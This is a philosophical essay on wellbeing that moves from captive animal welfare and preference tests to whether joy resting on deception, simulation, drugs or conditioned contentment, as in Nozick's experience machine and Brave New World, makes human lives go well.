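*A scientific conception of animal welfare that reflects ethical concerns* (Fraser, Weary and colleagues, 1997) identifies three concerns behind people's judgements about animals. The most obvious is that animals should feel well, with normal pleasures and no prolonged or intense fear or pain. By that standard, the contented lion is doing well, unless hunting would have given it much more pleasure than napping.

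Another concern is that animals should function well, which Fraser, in *Understanding animal welfare*, describes as basic health, especially freedom from disease and injury. The lion may do better in this respect than it would in the wild, where a kick from its prey can injure it. But an animal can function poorly without feeling bad. Fraser and colleagues give the example of a pig that breathes polluted air and develops lung damage without appearing to notice or mind.

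Finally, people want animals to lead natural lives in which they develop and use the abilities they evolved. The contented lion doesn't lead such a life, because its body is built for stalking and killing and it never does either.

The dispute is about whether that is a loss to the lion. *Understanding the multiple conceptions of animal welfare* quotes researchers who value natural behaviours because they are pleasurable and help animals to function. If those are the only reasons to value them, a contented lion that is as happy and healthy as it would otherwise have been has lost nothing. But others sometimes treat a natural life as good for an animal in itself, and on their view the lion has lost something even if it doesn't feel the loss. Hedonists and objective list theorists disagree in much the same way about Ned, though over friendship rather than hunting.

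A natural life also includes much suffering. Bandeli and colleagues cite estimates that between 39% and 76% of red fox cubs die young in the wild, whereas zoos lose fewer than 26% before the age of one. If natural living is good in itself, "natural living" should mean animals using their abilities, not everything that happens to them in the wild. Even then, it is hard to know how much using those abilities matters. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, observe that zoo animals have some freedoms that wild ones lack, such as freedom from hunger, but lack others, such as choice about what to do. They call for research that compares captive and wild lives, because we can't simply guess what is good for animals.

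More research may not settle disagreements about welfare. *Assessing animal welfare at the farm and group level* discusses a European Union committee that reviewed the evidence on intensively kept pigs in 1997, and an assessment on which scientists differed strongly. It draws a comparison with a dispute over the safety of a pesticide. The scientists involved thought that dispute was purely technical, but it came mainly from their different values. *Science, values and animal welfare* concludes that no purely objective method can combine the different aspects of welfare into one score. It recommends that scientists concentrate on finding, fixing and preventing particular problems.

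That recommendation partly supports the visitors at the fence. People with different ideas of a good life for a lion can agree that hours of pacing are a bad sign, because the pacing lion seems to be doing badly by several standards at once. The contented lion has no obvious problem, so the verdict on its life depends on which standard one accepts. Judging welfare without a theory therefore works best for lives that are going badly, but the future in question is full of lives that seem to be going very well.

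### Letting the animal choose

A preference test avoids some of this argument by letting the animal decide. In the simplest test, researchers give it access to two pens and record where it spends its time. This shows which pen it prefers but not how strongly, so researchers often make one option hard to reach. In experiments supported by UFAW, an animal welfare charity, some mice pushed open a door weighing more than three and a half times as much as they did to get into an enriched cage. Over a day, they would push a total of almost 30 times their own weight. For a 70-kilogram person, that would mean a door of about 245 kilograms and a total of about two tonnes over the day.

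A keeper could run a similar test on the contented lion by putting a heavy gate between it and a large enclosure with a lure to chase. If the lion sniffed the gate and went back to sleep, that would be some evidence that it has everything it wants. If it pushed until it was exhausted, it was less content than it looked.

For a desire theorist, such a test comes close to measuring welfare itself, at least if the animal knows what it is choosing. For a hedonist, it is only imperfect evidence about pleasure, because the mice, like B-19 with his button, may have wanted the enriched cage more than they liked being in it.

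Experience also affects the choice. A lion caged since birth might avoid open ground because it is strange. Latham and Mason (2010) write in *Frustration and perseveration in stereotypic captive animals* that when animals move from enriched to barren housing, some are protected against developing stereotypies, but others become more stereotypic than animals that have never lived anywhere better. Animals that have never known better housing may not be frustrated by its absence, which makes their calm harder to interpret.

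In *The Ethics of Captivity* (National Humanities Center, 2011), the philosopher Lori Gruen raises a similar worry about people. A confined person may believe she is doing well because her desires have changed to fit her situation. Gruen also accepts that getting what we want sometimes does us no good, and that a safe life under someone else's control may promote wellbeing more than a hard life of freedom. So we can't tell how well a captive is doing just from whether she is content or wants to leave.

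### Three lions and three societies

Three versions of the lion help to show what behaviour could reveal about a human future.

A lion may still pace after its conditions have improved. Similarly, people in a society might report joy at +80 but behave in ways that seem inconsistent with it. Their reports could be too high, or some older people could have kept habits from a terrible period that ended only a generation ago. Comparing them with younger people would help to tell which. If people who grew up after the improvement behave in the same way, the cause is probably how they live now.

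Now suppose keepers give the lion several linked enclosures and a choice of dens, and over the following months it stops pacing. This is the most encouraging version, and it is like society A, where people have real choices and know what they are choosing. Even here, it matters what replaced the pacing. The lion's life has very likely improved if it now explores, plays and watches the zebras, but it may just have given up if it lies facing the wall. If the pacing took a while to stop, that would not show that the new enclosures had failed, since Mason and Latham warn that a habit can persist after welfare has improved.

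Finally, if a vet drugs the lion and the pacing stops, what this shows about its welfare depends on what the drug did. *The putative welfare-reducing effects of preventing equine stereotypic behaviour* reports that naloxone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors, cut crib-biting in horses by 84%. The horses also rested more, so the drug may just have sedated them. The researchers took the result as a sign that crib-biting is rewarding. If so, the drug might have stopped the habit by taking away the comfort it gave, and the horses could have been worse off. Vets also use fluoxetine (Prozac), which Bandeli and colleagues mention as a treatment for stereotypies that are otherwise hard to eliminate. If fluoxetine relieves an animal's distress and leaves it alert, the animal is better off, at least in how it feels.

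The drugged lion corresponds to C, where the same possibilities apply. A drug might make people too sleepy to complain, take away the consolations they had found for themselves, or really cheer them up. Any of these would remove the outward signs of trouble. Mason and Latham say that people should reduce stereotypies only by addressing the motivations behind them. One good reason for this rule is that once someone sets out to suppress a warning sign, its absence is no longer reassuring. Breeding could have the same effect, since Kroshko and colleagues had to leave out mink bred for high or low levels of stereotypy.

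### What would count as human pacing

Repetition with no visible purpose doesn't reliably show that a person is doing badly. Many people run on treadmills, knit scarves they don't need or say the same prayer every morning because they enjoy it or find it calming. A human equivalent of pacing would be a useful sign only if happy people rarely did it and it became more common where other evidence shows lives are going worse. It should also be hard to fake in a survey.

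Suicide, self-harm, compulsive drug use and persistent attempts to leave are plausible signs of poor welfare in a society. Withdrawal is another, since some animals respond to stress by becoming inactive. An assessor would do better to compare the rates of these signs between societies than to single out the individuals who show them. In a bad society, a woman who keeps trying to escape may be faring better than a neighbour who no longer gets out of bed.

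An example with made-up numbers shows how much we could learn from the absence of such signs. Suppose 60% of societies where people are doing badly show them, compared with 10% of societies where people are doing well, and suppose we start out thinking the two kinds are equally likely. If we find the signs, the chance that people are doing badly rises from 50% to about 86%. If we find none, the chance that they are doing well rises to only about 69%. Now suppose somebody has drugged, trained or bred the signs away. A society where people are doing badly would then show them no more often than one where people are doing well, and finding none would leave the chance at 50%.

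Joy without behaviour like the lion's pacing is therefore a moderately good reason to think people are doing well, provided nobody has tampered with the signs. A human version of the preference test could strengthen it. For example, the people of C could stop taking the drug for a year, and those of D could spend a year in A. If nearly all of them went back to their old lives with a clear understanding of the alternative, that would be stronger evidence than another survey, though homesickness or a craving for the drug might explain some of their choices.

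Behaviour can help to expose a society where the +80 is false, but even perfect observation couldn't show whether B's joy is worth as much as A's. People who feel equally good and believe they have the same things will behave in much the same way. People in B have no reason to pace, because they all believe they have real friends. The same is true in the version of C where the drug leaves people clear-headed and cheerful.

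### Where people differ from lions

The most important difference between people and lions is that people can talk. Researchers took twenty years to go from thinking that caged carnivores pace because they can't hunt to thinking that itinerant species may need more control, and they still aren't sure. A person can say that her work is dull and nobody listens to her. If people in a future society can speak freely and know about the alternatives, what they say is likely to be far better evidence of their welfare than any human equivalent of pacing.

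People can also reflect on their situation, so the same conditions can affect them very differently. A monk may walk around the same small cloister every day for forty years and think his life well spent, while a political prisoner may hate being confined to a larger villa with better food. Measuring the space or counting the laps wouldn't show which of them was doing well. The standard of natural living is also harder to apply to people. Biologists can describe the life a lion evolved for, but people have lived as foragers, farmers, nuns and sailors, and none of these is obviously the natural human life.

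Because people have beliefs about their lives, they can also be deceived about them. In a reply to a comment on her essay (National Humanities Center, 2011), Gruen considers a person who is happily ignorant that he is a captive. She grants that life with a captor who meets all one's needs might be easier, and in some sense richer, but suggests that a life in which people play a major part in meeting their own psychological needs is better, all things considered. The captive would disagree that anything was wrong, and because he doesn't know he is confined, he has no reason to pace as the lion does.

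## Joy that rests on deception or simulation

Billions of people in society B are like Gruen's happily ignorant captive, because others stage the friendships and successes they enjoy. An assessor who knows this has to decide whether the joy is worth less to the people of B than the same joy is to the people of A.

### False pleasure in Plato

In Plato's dialogue *Philebus*, Socrates suggests that pleasures can be false in the same way as beliefs. Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, objects that when a man is pleased because of a mistake, only the belief is false.

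Socrates answers that a person who takes pleasure in something that isn't so still really feels pleasure, just as a person who believes something false still really believes it. His example is a man who pictures a heap of gold coming to him, with many pleasures to follow, and enjoys the picture. If no gold is coming, his pleasure is false because the picture misrepresents his future.

Whether this works depends on whether pleasure is a feeling or an attitude. If the man's pleasure is an attitude towards the gold, as on Feldman's account, it is about something he can be wrong about. If it is a warm feeling that his belief causes, as on the felt-quality account, Protarchus seems to be right that a false belief doesn't make the pleasure false, just as a false alarm can make someone's heart race without making the heartbeat false.

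Even if Socrates is right, false pleasures may be worth as much as true ones. A false belief is a bad belief because the point of believing things is to get them right, but getting things right is much less obviously the point of enjoying them. A hedonist can therefore call the joy in B false, in Plato's sense, and still value it at +80. To refute the hedonist, a critic needs a case in which a false pleasure seems to do someone less good than a true one.

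### The businessman who dies happy

In 1994, the philosopher Shelly Kagan gave an example of joy that rests on deception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes it as a comparison of two lives. In one, a successful businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him. In the other, he has exactly the same experiences, but everyone is deceiving him for personal gain. In Kagan's version, his wife is unfaithful, his children are nice to him so that they can borrow the car, and his business partner is embezzling, but he dies content without ever finding out.

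His death matters to the argument because he can no longer find out the truth, whereas Ned still might. A hedonist therefore has to say that the dead man's life went exactly as well for him as the life of a man whose family loved him. Many people find this hard to accept.

Some of their reaction may be anger at his family. Suppose instead that an astronomer spends forty years on a theory, wins prizes for it and dies happy. A year later, a new telescope shows the theory was wrong. Nobody lied to her. We might still pity her for being wrong, but probably less than we pity the businessman. If so, part of what seems bad about B is what the deceivers do. That could make B a worse society than A without making the lives in it worse to the same degree.

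In an essay for the John Templeton Foundation, the philosopher Stephen Law uses an example closer to B. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman has lived since birth on a television set that looks like a small American town. Actors play his friends and family, and a rather resentful actress plays his adoring wife. Law imagines a twin who has the same experiences in a real town, with a wife who loves him, and thinks the twin's life is far better. He grants that a pleasant illusion might be preferable to a deeply unpleasant reality.

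Truman is deceived about his wife, and he also lacks a wife who loves him. He could suffer either loss without the other. Suppose the actress playing his wife comes to love him and stays for his sake, but never tells him about the cameras. He has the affection he always thought he had, and is mistaken mainly about how it began. Now suppose instead that he learns the truth early on and enjoys her company anyway, as people enjoy talking to a friendly waiter. He no longer believes anything false, but nobody loves him. The second Truman seems to be missing much more than the first. If so, giving the people of B real friends would help them more than telling them the truth.

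### The experience machine

People in an experience machine lose contact with everything outside their own heads. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who stimulate people's brains to give them the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. Inside the tank, they think it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay out to look after others.

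Nozick thought we would not use the machine, and concluded, as Eliezer Yudkowsky later did about his own values, that more than happiness matters to us. Philosophers now usually treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation. It can be set out in six steps, of which Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, state the third and fourth:

1. Life in the machine would feel better from the inside than the life a person would otherwise have.
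2. If hedonism is true, the life that feels better is better for the person living it, so plugging in would be good for almost anyone.
3. Even when they set aside their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality.
4. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them in itself.
5. The best explanation of why reality matters in itself to so many people is that contact with it is good for people in itself.
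6. So something other than pleasure is good for people, and hedonism is false.

The argument needs the fifth step because people can be wrong about what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't value it is mistaken. The third and fourth steps are claims about what people prefer and why, so researchers can test them.

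Nozick gave three reasons for staying out of the experience machine. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone who had spent years in the machine would be neither brave nor kind, because there would be no fact about what he was like. Lastly, the machine confines people to a man-made world with nothing deeper behind it.

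The first two reasons have less force against B. A woman in B who gives a kidney to a friend really does something generous, even if the friend is an actor who never needed it. She is right about what kind of person she is, though mistaken about what she achieved. So someone who would never enter the tank could still think the people in B are doing fairly well.

In a later version, from 1989, Nozick asked about plugging in for the rest of one's life. He also thought that few of us would want our children to have great satisfactions that all depended on lies they would never detect, such as praise from critics who snickered behind their backs. Like the list theorists, he thought that we want contact with reality because it is important, and that our wanting it is not what makes it so. A desire theorist, by contrast, has to accept that the few people who really would like to spend their lives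 in the machine would be better off there.

### What people say they would choose

Nozick never tested whether people shared his preference. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) quotes the story he gave them. A Mr Smith comes to your door and tells you that your brain is in an experience machine by mistake, and that all your experiences so far have come from a computer program. You can go back to your real life, or you can stay connected, in which case he will remove your memory of the conversation.

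According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of the students who were told nothing about their real life wanted to return to it, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard inferred that people mostly want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is virtual. Psychologists call an irrational preference of this kind status quo bias. Ross reports that in one version of a second experiment, 59% of students chose to stay after being warned that life outside was not at all like the life they had known.

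Each of the first three groups had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. The prison result is more striking, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to show how much people's answers change when they start out inside the machine. But those students were choosing between the machine and prison, so they might have chosen the machine to avoid prison even if they valued reality a great deal.

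The other two groups are a fairer test, and their answers don't clearly favour either side. Rowland (2017) notes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that status quo bias in De Brigard's story favours the machine. About half the students chose reality anyway. The experiment gives us reason to think that people refuse Nozick's machine partly because they are attached to the life they have, but it doesn't show that they place no value on reality.

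In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), the philosopher Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias rather than reverse it. He surveyed four classes of first-year marketing and philosophy students, giving each student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (about 84%) chose reality. In the version Weijers designed to be least biased, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now live in one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

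This time 54.5% chose the machine. (Rowland reports 82 students, but the percentage fits the 77 in Weijers's own notes.) So the large majority for reality disappears when the choice is about a stranger who is equally used to both. Weijers concluded only that the Boris scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

That seems right, because a student who chose the machine for Boris needn't be a hedonist. The student could think that reality is good for Boris in itself but that the vastly greater pleasure in the machine outweighs it. Rowland calls this view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism" and argues that many people hold it. It would also explain why De Brigard's students were far more willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

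Some people also answer a different question from the one Nozick asked. In Weijers's survey, about a third of the students who refused the machine gave reasons that the description had ruled out, such as a worry that the machine might not work. Philosophers do not seem to be much better at following the instructions. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr reported that 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople who chose reality either ignored part of the scenario or imagined extra features.

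Basil Smith, another philosopher, doubts that the preference for one's present life is a bias. He argues that someone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone they know and has to start again in a strange place, and that it is rational to want to keep people and places one values. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, tested how much friends and family matter to the choice. Of 140 Americans who took an online survey, 42% said that the best thing for them would be to accept a permanent place in a machine. Another 101 read that all their family and friends had already gone into machines, and 68% of them would accept. Each machine held one person, so nobody could meet real friends by plugging in. People therefore seem to value reality much less once their friends and family have left it, although 32% would still have stayed.

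In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of people said they would use the machine, 53% would take an experience pill, and 89% would take a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the first two results as answers to the same question, because the experience pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Someone on the pill still has a real job and real friends, but may feel happier about them than the facts justify, which is closer to C than to B. The results suggest that people mind losing touch with the world more than they mind having feelings that don't fit it, though they may also reflect that pills are more familiar than tanks.

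Only one of these researchers asked about a whole future. Kelly Inglis (2021) described a machine that gives every sentient being constant, heroin-like pleasure without any virtual world, and asked people at a Chinese university whether this would be a good future to aim for. Only 5.3% said yes. Some may have found the idea boring or disgusting, in which case their answers would be a poor guide to their views on the lively, clear-headed people of C or B.

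In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) again argues that status quo bias may explain why people won't plug into the experience machine, and adds that they may also be averse to risk.

### Two lives that feel the same

A hedonist can use these findings to explain away the intuition that people are better off in reality. Matthew Silverstein offers a more ambitious explanation, in which pleasure shapes all our desires. We might have learned to want real friends because they usually make us happy, and then go on wanting them even in an imaginary case where fake friends would make us just as happy. This explanation depends on a controversial view of motivation. Even if it is right about where the desire came from, friendship could still be good for people in itself.

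Critics of hedonism can avoid status quo bias more simply by comparing two complete lives that feel exactly the same. Roger Crisp, who by 2006 was defending hedonism, compared a life that includes writing a great novel, making scientific discoveries and being brave, witty and loving with an identical series of experiences in a machine. Eden Lin recommended the same kind of comparison in 2016. The only question is which life is better for the person living it, since nobody has to leave a familiar life or decide whether to trust a machine. Kagan's businessman, Law's two Trumans and the people of A and B all fit this pattern.

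Rowland tested it on 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Boris must again choose between the machine and reality, but he will be equally happy in either. Seventy-three of them (about 90%) chose reality for him. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

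The survey didn't let people answer "equally good", which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this severely undermines the result. But Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most wrote that reality matters in itself. We would also expect people who saw no difference to split about evenly between the two options, and the survey's answers were clearly uneven.

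Another difficulty is what Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem. Suppose you are 95% sure that only pleasure matters. If both lives are equally pleasant, you should still choose the real one, because there is a 5% chance that reality is worth something and you lose no pleasure by choosing it. So a choice between equally happy lives can't show how much anyone values reality. That is a good reason not to read too much into the 90%, but it doesn't explain why someone like Law would say that one life is far better than the other.

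Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that moral judgements can distort the comparison. The real novelist and scientist in Crisp's example contributes to the world, while the person in the machine does not, and we may confuse being admirable with being well off. This objection works better against Crisp's example than Law's, because Truman's twin needn't do any more for the world than Truman does. The main difference is that the twin's wife loves him, which benefits him.

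In the two surveys about Boris, most respondents chose reality when the lives were equally happy, and about half chose the machine when it was vastly more enjoyable. The surveys had different respondents and neither group was large, but the pattern is what we would expect if people valued both pleasure and reality and disagreed about how to trade them off. Since the people of B are deceived and no happier than those of A, it is reasonable to think that they are worse off, though the surveys don't show by how much.

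### Multiplying joy by truth

Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism, set out in 2004, discounts pleasure taken in falsehoods, which gives one way to measure what is lost when joy rests on deception. Weijers notes that hedonists usually consider only what goes on in the mind, and that this version is an exception.

A simple form of the theory multiplies each joy by a truth factor. True joys get a factor of 1, so the people of A keep their full +80. For false joys, the factor could be 1, 0.5 or 0.1 (these values are illustrative). The table gives the value of a life in B if all or half of the person's joy is false.

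| Truth factor for false joys | All 80 points of joy are false | 40 points are true and 40 are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 44 |

With a factor of 1, the theory matches Bentham's view, and life in B is as good as life in A. If all the joys in B are false, a factor of 0.5 makes life there as good as an honest life with half the joy. A factor of 0.1 makes it barely worth living, and worse than an honest life at +10.

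The right-hand column is more realistic because a man in B also enjoys swimming, soup and the music of Haydn, which don't depend on what his friends think of him. If half his joy is of this kind, even the harshest factor leaves him at +44. B does worse as more of its joy comes from friendship and success.

Choices like the one about Boris could in principle help us find the factor. Suppose an honest life would be at +40 and a life in the machine, where all the joys are false, at +80. Someone who accepts the theory and chooses the machine must think the factor is above 0.5. Weijers says the machine is vastly more enjoyable but not by how much, so we can't work out a factor from this scenario.

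It can also be hard to tell which joys are false. When a man in B tells a joke, he may be pleased that everyone is laughing, which is true, or that they find him funny, which may not be. The same evening could be worth 80 or 8, depending on which of these pleases him. The people of A would have false joys too, since some rejoice in God's love and others in having seen through religion, and they can't all be right.

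Misery based on a false belief causes a worse problem. Suppose a mother wrongly believes for a year that her son has drowned. If we multiply her grief by 0.1 because he is alive, we have to say the year was hardly bad for her, which is very hard to believe. Feldman's followers could discount only pleasures, but they would then have to explain why truth should matter when people are happy and not when they are miserable. The mother's grief is bad mostly because of how it feels. Joy in B is probably good mostly because of how it feels too, so a factor of 0.1 looks much too low.

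Truth-adjusted hedonism may also misidentify what the people of B lose. They lack friends, but the theory can count this only by reducing the value of the pleasure they take in the friends they think they have. It therefore can't distinguish a Truman who doesn't know about the cameras but whose wife loves him from one who is equally mistaken about something trivial and equally pleased about it. An objective list theorist can leave the joy at +80 and count the missing friendship separately, as in Ned's case, which seems to describe B better. L. W. Sumner also has a reason to doubt B without adjusting the value of pleasure, because he requires that people's satisfaction with their lives be informed.

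The truth factor hardly reduces the value of the joy in C, because the people there know about the drug. If they are pleased simply that they feel wonderful, they are right about that, and their joy counts in full. Anyone who thinks C is as bad as B must object to something other than falsehood.

### Simulation without deception

Nozick's machine combines several features that could occur separately. His customers are in a simulation, don't know it, have no real company and mostly live out experiences chosen in advance. Nozick set aside whether the machine's experiences might make up a real world. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual worlds can be real.

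Chalmers holds that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of data in a computer. They exist, and they affect people and one another. A virtual tree is not a tree of wood and leaves, but some kinds of things are just as genuine in virtual form. A virtual calculator, for example, really calculates. Two people who talk in a virtual room have a real conversation, and if they become friends there, they are real friends.

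He also argues that people who have always lived in a simulation are right about most things. Their word "tree" has always referred to digital trees, so they are right when they say there is a tree in the garden. They don't know that the tree is ultimately made of data, but people who lived before anyone knew about atoms were also right about where the trees were.

This argument helps less with Nozick's customers, who grew up among ordinary trees and then had their memories altered. It also doesn't show that anyone loves Truman. If a program that feels nothing plays a woman's husband, she is wrong to think he loves her, even if Chalmers is right that their simulated house is real.

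It matters a great deal who else is in the simulation. Suppose two women meet in a virtual town. Each knows that the town is virtual and that the other is a real person. They talk every evening, and one helps the other through a divorce. Each has a real friend and believes nothing false about the friendship. But if one turned out to be a chatbot, the other would have reason to feel cheated. Law similarly thinks that we would have wasted our time on online friendships with AI systems that imitate people, even if we never found out what they were.

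People already meet in virtual worlds. Uszkai, Socaciu and Cernea (2022) observe in *Paladins with muscle cramps* that when Nozick wrote in 1974, the only real-life comparison he could offer was psychoactive drugs. They use online games instead, such as World of Warcraft and EVE Online, which large numbers of people play together. De Brigard discusses Second Life, a shared virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. These users know they are in a virtual world, and the friends they make there are other people. They haven't given up everything Nozick cared about, so their fulfilment is weaker evidence against him than it may seem.

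If ten billion people knowingly entered a virtual world, made their own choices there and met one another, their society would be a version of A. They might still miss something. A climber who reaches the top of a virtual Everest has solved a hard problem, but she knows she hasn't climbed Everest. People who care about wild animals or the open sea would have only imitations of them. Nozick's complaint about living in a man-made world applies here, though it also applies to some extent to anyone who rarely leaves a city.

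A harder case is a simulation that everyone shares but nobody knows about. Nozick thought a machine that gave everyone parts of the same illusion might be less objectionable than a separate machine for each person, but still objectionable. Chalmers's argument makes the shared simulation look better than that, at least for people born in it. They love real people who love them back, and most of what they believe about their surroundings is true. On the truth-adjusted theory, nearly all their joy would count in full. They are much better off than the people of B, whose friends are only pretending.

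They would still be wrong about some large matters. Their astronomers might spend their lives working out the history of stars that a computer had only begun simulating a few centuries before. Like the astronomer with the failed theory, they could die happy and still have missed something they cared about.

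## People shaped to be content

The people of society D are right about their friends and take no drug. They want little, get all of it, and feel as much joy as the people of A. One woman in D wants a warm room, the same six neighbours and singing in the evenings. She has these things and is at +80. Her teachers made sure she would never want to study, travel or have a say in the government of D, because D could not give her any of that.

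### The fox and the grapes

Her desires are adaptive preferences, meaning they have shrunk or changed to fit poor options. Elster (1983) named the idea in *Sour Grapes* and illustrated it with a fable in which a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and no longer wants them. In a preface to a later edition, the philosopher Richard Holton points out that the fox is mistaken, because the grapes are not sour. If the fox had stopped wanting them without believing anything false, he would have fitted in well in D.

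In the title chapter, *Sour grapes*, Elster uses the fox to object to utilitarians who judge an outcome by whether people get what they want. On their view, the fox loses nothing if he is denied the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects to go without, so his opinion is a poor reason for denying him the grapes. Holton adds a practical problem. If desires adapt without limit, people will end up satisfied whatever a planner does, so she can't use the aim of satisfying them to decide what to do. For example, D's planners could have met that aim by building universities or by training people not to miss them.

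A desire theorist can't settle the matter just by counting desires, because the result depends on how they are counted. Suppose a woman in A has 100 desires about her life, of which 80 are satisfied, while the woman in D has ten, all satisfied. D does better on the share of desires satisfied, by 100% to 80%. A does better if we subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones, by 60 to 10. Someone who cares only about avoiding frustration will prefer D, but must also say that a person who wanted nothing would be doing as well as anyone could. Parfit's restriction to global preferences, which dealt with the addict, doesn't help here, because the woman in D prefers her life as a whole and her upbringing shaped that preference too.

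Some people deliberately train themselves to want less. A Buddhist may learn not to want things she can't have, and Elster didn't object to such "character planning". He objected to the fox's change of desire because it happened unconsciously. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that this can't be the whole explanation, since most desires form unconsciously and nobody objects to hunger on those grounds. He suggests that the problem is covert influence, which can cause a desire only if it stays hidden. His example is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience members think they want ice cream because it is nice. Once they learn about the advertisements, they must either find their own reason for wanting it or see the desire as a planted craving. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on calling the grapes sour if he knew that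 he did so only because they were out of reach.

### Satisfaction in deprived lives

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum approached adaptive preferences by way of poverty and the position of women. Sen wrote about landless labourers and dominated housewives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they could not bear to grieve all the time. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which discusses young people who had turned down higher education, contrasts this with the fox in the fable of the sour grapes. The fox explains away a disappointment after the event, whereas Sen and Nussbaum are more concerned with self-abnegation.

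One of Sen's examples is a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Nussbaum met malnourished women in a dry part of southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about these conditions until a government programme reached them.

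LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* calls this phenomenon a widely voiced reason for rejecting happiness as an account of wellbeing. It is a good reason to distrust surveys. But a hungry woman who says she is fine is probably not at +80. Her low standards raise the satisfaction she reports, but she still feels tired and ill, so a hedonist can agree that she is badly off. D is a harder case because its people do feel the joy they report, and we can learn little about them from Sen's widows.

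### Who may overrule a contented person

The idea of adaptive preferences also gives outsiders a way to dismiss anyone whose life they dislike. They can say that a nun, or a woman who stays at home with six children, is content only because she has adapted. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has raised this worry about disabled people. When disabled people say they are doing well, others often put it down to adaptation.

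Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, replies that governments should give people capabilities, or real opportunities, and let each person decide whether to use them. A woman with enough food may still choose to fast. On this approach, D should open universities without requiring anyone to attend. But opening them would do little for people whose upbringing had removed their curiosity. Nussbaum also accepts that her list of capabilities goes against some women's preferences about their own lives.

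Serene Khader, in a 2011 book on adaptive preferences and women's empowerment, keeps the idea but gives outsiders less authority. She would suspect a preference if it conflicts with basic flourishing, it formed in bad conditions, and the person would probably give it up in better ones. She doesn't assume that such a person lacks autonomy. A woman who eats last, after her husband and sons, may have made a shrewd decision about the people she depends on. An outsider who suspects her preference has a reason to talk to her and work with her on changing her situation. If her situation improves and she still prefers to eat last, the outsider was probably wrong to suspect it.

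Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) goes further and argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. Bruckner would separate the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them. The nun's preferences pass this test, but the test is less reliable in a case Colburn takes from Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. Her appraisal favours obedience, although her reluctance to wash up may be the more independent attitude.

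Khader's approach has a similar problem in D. It relies on people changing their minds when conditions improve, which is less likely the more thoroughly D's teachers have shaped them to be content.

### The Controller and the Savage

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a society much like D, with some of C mixed in. Its rulers grow embryos in bottles and sort them into castes. Technicians reduce the oxygen supply of future Epsilons, who will do the most menial work, so that they grow up small and dim. Nurses let Delta babies crawl towards books and flowers, then frighten them with sirens and electric shocks until they scream at the sight of either. Beta children hear recordings in their sleep about how lucky they are to be Betas. The hatchery's director tells visiting students that the purpose is to make people like what they have to do.

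Conditioning fits people's wants to their lives in advance, and the drug soma relieves whatever unhappiness is left over. The conditioning doesn't seem to work very well, since so many characters take soma. Readers who find the novel's people hollow may be reacting to the conditioning's shortcomings or to the drug, and neither reaction would be an objection to D.

The argument about conditioning comes near the end, between Mustapha Mond, a World Controller, and John the Savage, who grew up on a reservation in New Mexico with a volume of Shakespeare. John asks why people can't see *Othello* instead of the rubbish they watch. Mond agrees that *Othello* is better, but says nobody in a stable society could write it, because tragedy needs instability, and nobody would understand it. He thinks contentment always looks squalid beside the dramas that misery produces. John also asks why Mond doesn't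 make everyone an Alpha, the cleverest caste. Mond describes an experiment that put 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus with no one beneath them. They schemed to avoid the dull jobs, and within six years a civil war had killed 19,000 of them. Mond says Epsilons, the lowest caste, don't mind such jobs. John then claims the right to be unhappy. Mond points out that this includes the right to disease, hunger and constant fear of tomorrow, and John accepts them all.

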